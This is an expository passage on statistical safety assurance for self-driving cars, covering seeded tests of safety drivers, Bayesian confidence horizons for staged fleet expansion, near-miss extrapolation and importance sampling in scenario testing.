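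An assessor cannot work out from any of this how much c improved. When Uber resumed testing, it stayed on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with different software and two people in each car. Even if it had no incidents there, nobody could say how much of that was due to the camera or the second person.

### Testing the monitor with artificial failures

A developer can measure c with *seeded tests*, which are artificial failures inserted into the monitor's work to see whether the monitor catches them. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the picture, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. If the screener lets it through, the software records a miss, which harms nobody because the bag never contained the weapon.

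This solves the main problem with natural failures, that nobody knows how many there were, because the developer knows exactly how many artificial ones it inserted. If drivers catch 135 out of 150, the estimate of c is 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.025. If they catch all 150, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/150, or 2%, on the share they miss, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that c is at least 0.98. If they miss two, this lower bound drops to about 0.96. The assessor can use the lower bound when working out what to conclude from an empty log.

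Waiting for natural failures would take far longer. A car that fails once every 100,000 miles would have to drive 15 million miles to produce 150 failures, and the developer would still have to find out how many the drivers had missed.

Seeded tests can be misleading if the artificial failures are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose half of a car's real failures are obvious and half are subtle, and that drivers catch 99% of the obvious ones and 70% of the subtle ones. Overall, they catch 84.5%. If the developer seeds only obvious failures, it will measure a catch rate of 99% and expect drivers to miss one failure in 100, when they actually miss more than 15. To avoid this, the developer can test each type separately and weight the results by how often each type occurs. But it has to estimate those frequencies largely from logged catches, which underrepresent subtle failures because drivers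 miss more of them.

A test can overestimate how reliably people catch failures if it presents failures too often. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people caught 93% of tools when half the images contained one, but only 70% when tools were rare. A developer that tests its drivers for an afternoon on a simulator, with a failure every five minutes, risks a similar error, because the drivers will expect trouble more than they do in ordinary driving.

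Mixing the tests into normal work avoids part of this problem. If drivers can't tell artificial failures from real ones, they will be equally ready for both, and the measurement will be accurate for as long as the tests continue. The tests may also improve performance. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people stay accurate when targets became rare again. In the study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught the most faults when the computer's reliability kept changing, and seeded tests could make a dependable car seem less consistent without making it more dangerous. But if a developer stops the tests because the scores are good, drivers may lose the alertness that produced those scores.

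A large fleet can test drivers with artificial failures and still keep the tests fairly rare. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 60,000 miles a day. With one artificial failure every 10,000 miles, the fleet gets six a day and reaches 150 in 25 days, while each driver gets one only about every 400 hours. That is still ten times as often as a real failure in a car that fails every 100,000 miles. The tests also measure only the average driver. If nine drivers in ten catch 99% of failures and the tenth catches half, the average is 94%. At one test every 400 hours, it would take years to identify the weak drivers, and gaze cameras are much better suited to finding them.

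Seeding failures is harder on a road than in an airport, because nobody can ethically make a car swerve at a real cyclist to see whether the driver reacts. The developer could use dummies on a closed track, where drivers would know they are being tested. On public roads, it could use harmless errors, such as a display showing that the car is about to turn into a closed street. This would test whether drivers notice and respond to a wrong plan, but not whether they could brake in time for a pedestrian. Using both tests would cover both skills, but only separately.

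A developer can also seed only the failures it has thought of. Uber could have tested its drivers with pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, because it already trained them for that. But it could not have designed a test for a failure nobody had imagined, and such failures are among the main reasons for having a person in the car. An assessor has to judge how the driver would cope with them, and a measured catch probability can support that judgement but not replace it.

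## How much do prior evidence and gradual expansion add to a clean record?

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies when test driving is the only evidence. Engineers have usually run a car in simulation and on closed tracks before it reaches a public road, and have checked its simpler parts by traditional methods. If that work gives good reason to think the car is safe, fewer clean miles may be enough. A developer can also start with a smaller claim, such as that its cars will go the next six months without an incident. If they do, the developer can use those six months as evidence for a claim about a longer period.

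### How a clean record changes a belief

An assessor's *prior confidence* is the probability they give to a safety claim before considering the operating record. To update it using Bayes' rule, the assessor converts it to odds and multiplies them by how many times more likely the record is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a car is either good, with one hazardous failure every 10 million miles on average, or bad, with one every 500,000. A good car has a 90% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and a bad one has a 14% chance. A clean million miles is 6.7 times as likely with the good car. After seeing that same record, an assessor who was 50% sure that the car was good should be 87% sure, one who started at 90% should be 98% sure, and one who started at 10% should be 43% sure.

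With more driving, they would come to agree. After five million clean miles, even the sceptic should be more than 99.9% sure. But when the failures are deaths, reaching agreement takes hundreds of millions of miles, and the developer has to make decisions long before then.

Real cars can have many different failure rates, not just two, so a full calculation needs a probability for every possible rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can supply these. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software expert sees few products and rarely learns the true failure rate of the good ones. Analysts therefore often choose a mathematically convenient curve for the probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the answer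 depends heavily on this choice when there are few or no failures.

A pessimistic prior can also make the assessor far too optimistic. Suppose they think a car is equally likely to be faultless or so bad that it fails on 99 trips out of 100. After one clean trip, they would be 99% sure that the car was faultless, because a car that bad would almost certainly have failed.

### From 275 million miles to 69 million

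Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Salako and Muhammad applied to safety monitors, doesn't require the assessor to choose a curve. The assessor might state only that they are 90% confident that the failure rate is below a certain level, and CBI gives the lowest final confidence compatible with that statement.

Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to Kalra and Paddock's question. They imagined a company that aims for a fatality rate one hundredth that of human drivers, or about one death every 9 billion miles. Before road testing begins, an assessor is 90% confident that the company has met this goal. The assessor then needs about 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident of a much weaker claim, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

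The calculation is short because the most pessimistic beliefs turn out to be simple. If the car has met the goal, its death rate is exactly at the goal. If it hasn't, its rate is just above the human one. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test, so a slightly too dangerous one is the hardest to rule out. After N clean miles, the odds that the car is as safe as a human driver are

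[θ/(1−θ)] × exp((p − ε)N),

where θ is the prior confidence, p is the human death rate and ε is the company's goal. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. A prior confidence of 90% already gives 9 to 1, so the driving only has to multiply the odds by 2.1.

The table uses this formula for other levels of prior confidence. The last column refers to the same 100-car fleet as before.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean miles for 95% confidence | Time for the 100-car fleet |
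|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 22 years |
| 50% | 273 million | 12.5 years |
| 90% | 69 million | 3.2 years |
| 95% | none | none |

The distance an assessor needs to see driven without a death depends heavily on their prior confidence. An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Starting at 90% instead reduces the required distance by about 200 million miles, so the evidence for that higher starting confidence has to be as convincing as 200 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no road testing.

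A single death would also erase the saving, because the same method would then require about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. CBI has to allow for a sceptic who believes that a car meeting the goal would practically never kill anyone, and who would therefore take one death as near proof that the car has missed it.

A less demanding target requires fewer clean miles. If a farm vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, and an assessor is already 90% confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000, fewer than 1,000 clean miles are enough for 95% confidence that it meets this target.

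### How far ahead a clean record reaches

Often the developer needs to know whether the cars can run for another year without an incident, rather than their failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) answer this question with a formula that Strigini and Povyakalo derived nine years earlier.

Let P be the prior probability that the car has no safety-relevant fault, meaning that its design would never cause an incident however far it drove. The car has completed some amount of operation without an incident, and the developer wants to run it for k times that amount. If the car does have a fault, let x be the chance that it would have got through the past operation without an incident anyway. The probability of a clean future, given the clean past, is then

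[P + (1−P)x<sup>k+1</sup>] / [P + (1−P)x].

The denominator is the probability of the clean past, which either a faultless car or a lucky faulty one could have produced. The numerator is the probability that both the past and the future are clean. A faulty car has to avoid incidents for k+1 times as long, so its x is raised to the power k+1.

The value of x is unknown because nobody knows how often the car would fail if it had a fault. The assessor therefore tries every value between 0 and 1 and uses the one that gives the lowest probability. The table shows this calculation for P = 0.9 and k = 5, assuming that the car has driven a million clean miles and the developer is asking about the next five million.

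| How often the car fails, if it has a fault | Chance of a clean first million (x) | Chance that the same car survives the next five million | Overall probability of a clean future |
|---|---|---|---|
| once in 100,000 miles | 0.00005 | practically zero | nearly 1 |
| once in a million miles | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.96 |
| once in 2.7 million miles | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| once in 10 million miles | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
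| once in 100 million miles | 0.99 | 0.95 | nearly 1 |

A car that fails very often would have failed already in the first million miles, and one that fails very rarely will probably complete the next five million without failing. The worst case is a car in between that fails about once in 2.7 million miles, because it has a good chance of completing the first million without a failure but a poor chance of completing the next five. Even then, the overall probability of no failures in the next five million miles is about 0.94, so the assessor can claim at least that much without knowing anything about x.

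Without a driving record, the assessor could have claimed only 0.9, the probability that the car has no fault. The clean million miles added about four percentage points.

The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation over which an assessor can support a required probability of no incident. If a developer requires a 94% probability and the assessor's prior probability P is 0.9, a million clean miles give a horizon of five million miles. The next table, from Bishop and colleagues, lists the P needed for different horizons.

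| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A clean record adds a lot of confidence over short horizons but little over long ones. An assessor who thinks a fault is as likely as not can still be 95% confident about a further distance one-fifth as long as that already driven. For a horizon a hundred times as long as the record, the assessor must be almost 95% sure at the start to be 95% sure at the end. Littlewood and Strigini's 1,000-hour test likewise added only four percentage points to the chance of surviving a million hours.

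### Whether the record includes catches

The formula assumes that a fault would have shown up in past operation in the same way as it will in future operation. A safety driver breaks this assumption if the developer counts only incidents. If the driver catches 98% of hazardous failures, a million supervised miles without an incident provide only as much evidence as 20,000 incident-free miles without a driver. At k = 5, this reduces the horizon for driverless operation from five million miles to 100,000.

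Counting the failures that drivers catch restores most of the evidence. Bishop and colleagues let the assessor define a "mishap" as any event that could have caused an accident. They think safety work would normally call for this definition, although the available data may cover only serious accidents. If 99% of hazardous failures appear in the log, as catches or as visible incidents, a million miles with no logged failures gives a horizon of 4.95 million miles. If drivers catch half the failures and only a tenth of the rest appear in the log, the horizon is 2.75 million miles.

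This stricter count suits only a car that is already very good, because a single failure caught by the human ends the clean record. The car that fails once every 10,000 miles would lose its clean record almost immediately.

### Why a growing fleet uses up the horizon faster

A horizon measured in miles becomes shorter in months when more cars share it. If a fleet stays the same size and k is 5, two clean months support the next ten, and one clean year supports the next five. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time. Reaching six times the present total then takes only √6, or about 2.45, times as long. After one clean year, the horizon is therefore about a year and a half:

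future time = (√(k+1) − 1) × past time.

Even so, the horizon keeps growing as long as production is steady and nothing goes wrong. Sudden expansion shortens it. After five years of steady production, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the company then quadruples its production rate, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes another three clean years to recover.

Bishop and colleagues give the example of a fleet of vehicles on a closed site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for two years, which gives 120 vehicle-months of experience and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. The same five vehicles would take ten years to reach that horizon, but if ten new vehicles join every month, it shrinks to about ten months. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months. A decision-maker can use such a calculation to choose a pace of expansion that leaves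 enough time to notice problems.

Bishop and colleagues give a much more cautious example for cars on public roads. The assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is no worse than one in 100 million km, which is near the human rate for fatal accidents, and requires 90% confidence of no accident. This gives k = 3. One test car drives 10,000 km in the first month, followed by three cars in the second and nine in the third. At the end of the third month, the fleet has 13 clean car-months and its horizon is 39 car-months, so the nine cars can run for another 4.3 months.

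### The same argument for aircraft

The idea of building confidence in stages came to self-driving cars from aviation. American rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) tries to explain how certifiers can reasonably approve software under this rule.

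Developers of aircraft software follow a guidance document called DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for a much less critical level. By the time they do the work to meet these objectives, they don't expect it to reveal faults. Rushby and colleagues argue that the work is valuable because it makes people more confident that the software has none. This confidence is the P in the formula.

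An aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000, far too few to support a prediction for the whole lifetime. But certifiers only need confidence in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

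Suppose P is 0.92 and certifiers require 95% confidence at each stage, so k is 5. The 1,000 test flights support another 5,000, which ten aircraft each flying three times a day would complete in about five and a half months. The 6,000 clean flights then support another 30,000. After seven stages, the total would exceed 100 million flights.

However, 95% confidence at every stage does not mean 95% confidence in the whole sequence. Certifiers initially put the probability of a fault at 8%. A fault would eventually cause a failure if the fleet flew long enough, so the chance of a failure at some stage could be as high as 8%. The later stages look safer only because their estimates are conditional on the earlier stages ending without a failure.

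Rushby and colleagues present this as a theory to test. They suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 software systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw. The answers would show whether experts can estimate P and whether it is high enough for the argument to work.

### Where would 90% confidence come from?

Expensive development does not guarantee a high P. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the control system for the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of evidence that could support a high P. A company may have built many similar products with the same process and found no faults in them, or its checks may be known to catch a very high share of faults. In both cases, nobody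 can be certain that an old product was faultless, because it may not have failed yet.

Neither argument suits a learned driving system well. Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence that a car for public roads has no safety-relevant fault. They are more hopeful about a truck in a mine, where the surroundings are simple and a separate safety subsystem that brakes for obstacles might be simple enough to verify thoroughly. Dangerous situations in city traffic are more complicated, and a subsystem that braked whenever the situation was uncertain would make the car too slow to be useful.

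Assessors can relax the requirement by asking for a very low failure rate instead of zero. In the example with nine test cars, the assessor was 80% confident in a rate of one accident in 100 million km. A car with that accident rate has a 1% chance of an accident over the first million km, so treating it as faultless makes little difference over that distance, though the same approximation would be badly wrong over 100 million km.

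A more exact calculation has a different drawback. If the assessor starts with some confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 trips, the most pessimistic interpretation is that the good cars fail exactly that often, even after a billion clean trips, which is absurd. The developer would need other evidence, such as further simulation or verification, to support a stricter limit while the fleet is growing. In an earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues said that justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety now expected of self-driving cars was an unsolved problem. The 69 million miles are therefore best read as the number of miles such beliefs would save if someone could defend them.

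The argument also fails after a single incident caused by the car's own design, because the probability that the car has no fault becomes zero and the argument no longer gives a horizon. Bishop and colleagues defend this for the early phase. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million km, an accident in the first 100,000 km strongly suggests that something is wrong.

But the method eventually stops working for a successful fleet. A car that meets a target of one accident in 100 million km has about a 10% chance of having had one after 10 million km, and a 50% chance after 70 million. At that point, the formula treats an accident the same way whether it came from bad luck or a dangerous design. Ordinary statistics can take over much later, when there are enough accidents to count, but Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves a gap before then. Repairing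 the car after an accident doesn't necessarily restore confidence either, because with machine learning the failure rate may rise and fall over successive repairs without lasting improvement.

### Does gradual expansion put the public at undue risk?

In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on testing safety-critical systems, Koopman objects to developers using incident-free test miles to justify further testing, even if they add an argument that the system is "probably perfect", which is close to what P expresses. He has the same objection to releasing software updates in phases. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that "safety testing" without a driver is unsafe and that gradual expansion will not fix this.

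In the example with nine test cars, the cars would drive 390,000 km (about 242,000 miles) over the 4.3 months, and the assessor accepts up to a 10% chance of an accident. If the accidents are fatal ones, human drivers would have about a 0.26% chance of causing one over that distance, so the accepted limit is nearly 40 times as high. The true risk may be much lower than 10%, which is the most pessimistic value, but the calculation does not rule out a risk that high. To bring the limit down to the human level, the assessor would need about 99.7% confidence instead of 90%.

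If a safety driver catches 98% of hazardous failures and the company stops at the first failure, the 10% chance of a failure becomes a 0.2% chance of an accident, slightly below the human figure. Without a safety driver, the first evidence that the assessor was wrong about the car could be a death. Koopman's objection is therefore much stronger against fleets without safety drivers than against supervised ones, as long as the drivers really do catch that many failures.

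The 2022 paper can answer part of the objection. Bishop and colleagues agree that a clean record alone is not enough, because if P is zero, the formula's lowest value is zero however far the car has driven. Their method also makes the accepted risk explicit and shows when a company is expanding too fast, a limit that a company expanding on intuition would lack. They claim only that the method works for the early operation of cars on public roads, and probably for the whole life of vehicles in controlled environments.

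The paper cannot show that a particular P is justified, or that 10% is an acceptable risk for people who never agreed to it. If the company has overestimated P, every horizon calculated from it will be too long, and no one will discover the error until something fails.

Koopman proposes basing confidence on a *safety case* instead, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer using one would presumably expand only when the evidence for each part of the argument was good enough, whatever the number of clean miles. At Uber, a safety case would have needed a claim about pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. Before anyone was hurt, a reviewer could have rejected that claim or accepted it only with proof that the drivers were attentive.

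The two approaches are compatible to some extent. Bishop and colleagues see their work as a mathematical form of a safety argument that grows with operating experience, and a good safety case is the most natural source for P. But the approaches differ on what should allow the next expansion. Under the formula, a clean period is enough if P is high. Under a safety case, a harmless event that contradicted one of the case's claims could also stop an expansion, even if there had been no incidents.

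Supporters of staged release think a company can limit harm by reacting quickly. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, an essay about testing robotaxis, recommends learning as much as possible with safety drivers and simulators, then running a closely tracked trial without drivers and withdrawing the cars if their incident rate is too high. It argues that a car far below the standard would be withdrawn very quickly. This is plausible for minor collisions, which are frequent enough to give an early warning, but it offers less protection against deaths. A fleet of 100 cars that killed one person per 10 million miles, about ten times the human rate, would drive for five and a half months on average before the first death.

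### When the software or the surroundings change

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that every software update, equipment change or new area of operation can make old data less useful for prediction. A bad update could make a fleet that has been safer than human drivers more dangerous overnight. Bishop and colleagues accept that their model applies to cars under rapid development only for short periods between upgrades. Operators of safety-critical equipment in factories and mines have traditionally avoided changes for this reason.

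Changes of place and season cause the same difficulty even when the car doesn't change. A developer cannot use a clean summer record to predict how the car will perform in winter, and a single test car cannot visit every region where a future fleet will operate.

If an assessor were certain that the new version was at least as safe as the old one, they could count the old version's miles as the new version's, and any error would be on the side of caution. Zhao and colleagues calculated what happens when the assessor is only fairly sure. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor wants the same 95% confidence in the new one.

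| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the distance required. At 80%, the assessor needs more miles than the 69 million that were enough for the old version, even though the old evidence is favourable. This is because the assessor had 90% prior confidence that the old version met the company's goal, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. If similar evidence supports the new version directly, assessing it from scratch could be quicker.

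In this model, a longer clean record for the old version can be a disadvantage. At first, it makes both versions look better. But once the record is extremely long, the assessor is convinced that the old version was exceptionally safe, and the remaining doubt is whether the new one is worse, which more miles with the old version cannot resolve.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a similar method for a car that stays the same while its surroundings change. In the paper's example, a car has driven through autumn and winter in one city, and the developer wants to use this record for spring and summer. The paper counts *scenarios* (short sequences of traffic events) instead of miles. Difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of the total in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones,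 so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

The assessor also has 80% prior confidence, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The goal is to show that it fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor's confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, after which more winter scenarios add little. In this example, 1,000 of the older winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 summer ones.

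The limit makes sense because winter driving cannot show whether summer has dangers of its own, such as more cyclists or low evening sun. To get past the limit, the developer has to drive in summer or find better reasons to believe that summer is no worse. The level of 0.9 depends on the assessor's prior beliefs and on the target, so it is not a general rule. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and left out the proof of their result.

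They leave software updates to future work. Weather records and traffic counts can support the claim that summer is no harder than winter, but they cannot show that a retrained driving system is no worse than the one it replaces. The developer would have to compare the two versions directly, and that comparison would also need enough failures to reveal a difference.

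## What can be measured when incidents are missing?

Crashes are too rare to show within months whether a retrained driving system is worse than the previous version. Near-crashes happen much more often, so developers can count those instead. They can also create dangerous situations in a simulator or on a test track, or pay people to search a system's ordinary work for mistakes. In each case, it is hard to estimate the rate of failures in real use from the data.

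### Near misses and hard braking

A *near miss* is an event that almost ends in a crash. Researchers at Virginia Tech, who study recordings of ordinary people's driving, count an event as a near miss when somebody has to brake or swerve rapidly to avoid a crash and succeeds. In *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, McClafferty and Walker (2024) add that the person often has two seconds or less to respond. Many of a safety driver's catches are near misses by this definition, but it also includes events in which the car itself brakes at the last moment or a cyclist swerves out of the way.

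Sensors can measure how close two road users came to colliding. *Time to collision* is how long they would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 15 metres from a stationary queue and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Researchers often treat anything below that as a serious conflict.

Hard braking is even easier to record. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches of road as crashes did. In both states, stretches with more hard braking also had more crashes, even after adjusting for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps.

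But the relationship was much stronger in Virginia than in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, ten times as much hard braking went with about 70% more crashes in Virginia and only about 5% more in California. Hard braking can therefore help identify dangerous roads, but a developer can't use a conversion factor from one place to estimate the number of crashes in another. Li and colleagues also compared roads rather than drivers, and a self-driving car might brake early and hard more often than a person does and still crash less.

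### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Hydrologists and insurers use *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics, to estimate the chance of events more extreme than any on record. In traffic research, a crash can be treated as an encounter whose time to collision reaches zero. Researchers can then estimate the chance of a crash from the pattern among near misses, without a fixed factor for converting near misses to crashes.

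Suppose that in a million miles a fleet has 2,000 encounters with a time to collision below one second, 1,000 below 0.9 seconds, 500 below 0.8, and so on, halving with each further tenth of a second. The number halves ten times between one second and zero, so we should expect about two crashes per million miles, even if the fleet hasn't had any yet.

Real data may not fall so regularly. Statisticians therefore choose a threshold of s seconds and estimate the share of encounters below it that would end in a crash as

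(1 + ξs/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>.

Here σ describes how fast the numbers decline just below the threshold, and ξ (xi) describes whether the decline then slows (ξ above zero) or speeds up (ξ below zero). As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(−s/σ), which is the steady halving in the example. The table shows how much ξ matters when σ stays the same.

| Time to collision below | Decline slows (ξ = 0.1) | Steady halving (ξ = 0) | Decline speeds up (ξ = −0.1) |
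|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.7 seconds | 300 | 250 | 190 |
| 0.5 seconds | 100 | 63 | 28 |
| 0 (a crash) | 10 | 2 | 0.015 |

The fleets have fairly similar numbers at 0.7 seconds, but the first would have about 700 times as many crashes as the last. A developer could tell the fleets apart with 2,000 near misses. With only 50, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.14, and the data would be compatible with all three fleets.

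The method also assumes that the pattern continues beyond the observed events, which *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes as the process being smooth enough to extrapolate. The Tempe crash shows how this assumption could fail. A car that recognises pedestrians but brakes slightly late will have near misses of varying closeness. A car that doesn't recognise a pedestrian's path until it is too late may go straight from apparently normal driving to an impact. Its near misses with people it did recognise would give little indication of how often this happens.

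A safety driver complicates the calculation further, because the recorded time to collision reflects what the car and driver did together. The developer would first have to use counterfactual replay to estimate how close each encounter would have come to a collision if the driver had not taken over.

### A test against real crashes

Researchers have had mixed results when comparing these estimates with crash records. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes promising results from an early study and relatively high errors in a later one. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that researchers have since used self-driving cars' sensor data to estimate crash risk in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. But *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), which used Waymo's data, had no crashes to compare with its estimates.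 It could only check whether its model predicted near misses in data set aside for testing.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds, using a machine learning model of how people drive. They simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times, extrapolated from the simulated near misses to a yearly number of crashes, and compared that number with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023.

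When they analysed each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates. When they pooled the five hours, only three predictions did, although the average error fell slightly. An older simulator with fixed driving rules, which they had not adjusted to these junctions, gave only zeros or invalid results.

Five correct predictions out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the crash rates imply only 17 crashes at all five junctions in three years, which makes the confidence intervals wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have been right all five times. The formula printed in the paper also scales the crash probability up by time but doesn't multiply it by the number of near misses, which a full calculation would do. The study therefore shows that such predictions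 can be roughly the right size, but not that an assessor could rely on them to approve a car.

Crashes in the simulator were much less realistic than near misses. At one junction, the machine learning model produced the equivalent of 47,304 crashes a year, compared with under three in reality. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model learned from recordings that contained many near misses but few or no crashes. A simulator that imitates everyday driving well can therefore still be wrong about crashes, which matter most.

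### Do minor and severe events have the same causes?

Herbert Heinrich, an influential early writer on industrial accidents, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. If such a ratio held everywhere, a company could estimate serious accidents by counting minor ones. The usual objection is that frequent minor events may have different causes from rare severe ones, so reducing minor events would not necessarily reduce severe ones.

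Data on human drivers support the objection to a fixed ratio. Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*, analysed 22 million miles of ordinary driving in the United States. Per million miles, drivers aged 35 to 54 were at fault in about 103 near crashes and four crashes, and drivers aged 70 and over in 73 near crashes and 23 crashes. An assessor who counted only near crashes would have judged the older drivers safer, although they crashed almost six times as often.

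A near miss requires a dangerous situation and a successful escape from it, so a driver who gets worse at escaping may have fewer near misses and more crashes. Seacrist and colleagues found that the odds of an evasive manoeuvre were 61 times higher in near crashes than in crashes, partly because a near crash by definition includes such a manoeuvre by someone. A software update that weakened a car's emergency braking could therefore lower its near-miss count while making the car more dangerous.

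Selecting near misses can also introduce bias. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (Jonasson and Rootzen, 2014) used extreme value methods to look for this bias in an earlier study of 100 cars. It found a severe discrepancy between crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead and the near crashes meant to represent them.

Other evidence is more favourable. McClafferty and Walker cite Guo and colleagues' conclusion that crashes and near crashes appear to have similar causes and that their frequencies are strongly related. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) studied trains that passed stop signals on Dutch railways and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. In American mines, less severe events helped predict a later death at the same mine, though *The safety triangle*, ISHN's interview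 about that research, reports that the result depended on how the researchers defined severity.

These findings suggest that near misses are most useful for predicting crashes of the same kind. A developer can test this by sorting near misses and crashes by cause and checking whether a change that reduces one also reduces the other. For a failure that rarely produces near misses, such as overlooking a certain kind of pedestrian, the developer has to create the situation deliberately.

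### Testing rare situations often

Suppose one traffic scenario in 1,000 involves a pedestrian crossing an unlit road, and the car fails in 2% of these scenarios and in no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or one in 50,000 scenarios. If the developer tests 10,000 scenarios in the same proportions as real traffic, about ten will involve such a pedestrian, and the car will probably handle all of them correctly.

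*Importance sampling* means testing important situations more often than they occur in use, then correcting the results for the difference. The developer might run 5,000 tests with a pedestrian on an unlit road and 5,000 without. The car would fail about 100 times. Without the correction, the failure rate would be 100 out of 10,000, or 1%, which is 500 times too high.

To correct this, the developer gives each result a weight equal to the scenario's share of real traffic divided by its share of the tests. For the pedestrians, the weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The 100 failures count as 0.2 of a failure in 10,000 scenarios, which gives the right rate of one in 50,000. Without this method, the developer would need about five million scenarios to see 100 failures and estimate the rate as precisely.

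The 5,000 ordinary scenarios are a weakness in this calculation. The car passed them all, but by the rule of three its failure rate in ordinary scenarios could still be as high as 3 in 5,000. Because these scenarios make up 99.9% of real traffic, such failures could add up to 30 times the failure rate the developer has just measured. To lower this upper bound to one in 50,000, the developer would need about 150,000 ordinary scenarios without a failure. Testing difficult situations saves a lot of work only if there is other good evidence that the car is safe in easy ones.

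The weights may also be wrong. If pedestrians cross unlit roads three times as often in another city, that scenario's contribution to the failure rate triples there. A developer who leaves a scenario off the list effectively gives it a weight of zero.

### Why scenario testing needs better statistics

Developers often test difficult scenarios without calculating a failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that such developers lack a sound way to decide when to stop testing or to estimate the remaining risk. A car might pass at least one test for every scenario on a list, but this doesn't show how often it would fail in use. To calculate that, the developer has to multiply the failure probability in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs and add up the results, as the example with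 pedestrians did for two types.

Zhao and colleagues also question whether testing selected scenarios is always better than ordinary driving at finding important faults. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 types of scenario, and the car has a fault that affects only one type. That type gets 100 tests. If it makes up 0.1% of real driving, 10,000 scenarios drawn from real driving would include only about ten of that type, so the selected tests are more likely to reveal the fault. If it makes up 20%, the real-driving sample would include about 2,000 and be more likely to reveal the fault.

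Even a test programme that finds many faults may barely improve safety. Fixing 20 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years would reduce the risk much less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years. A search for unusual scenarios may find many faults that rarely cause failures.

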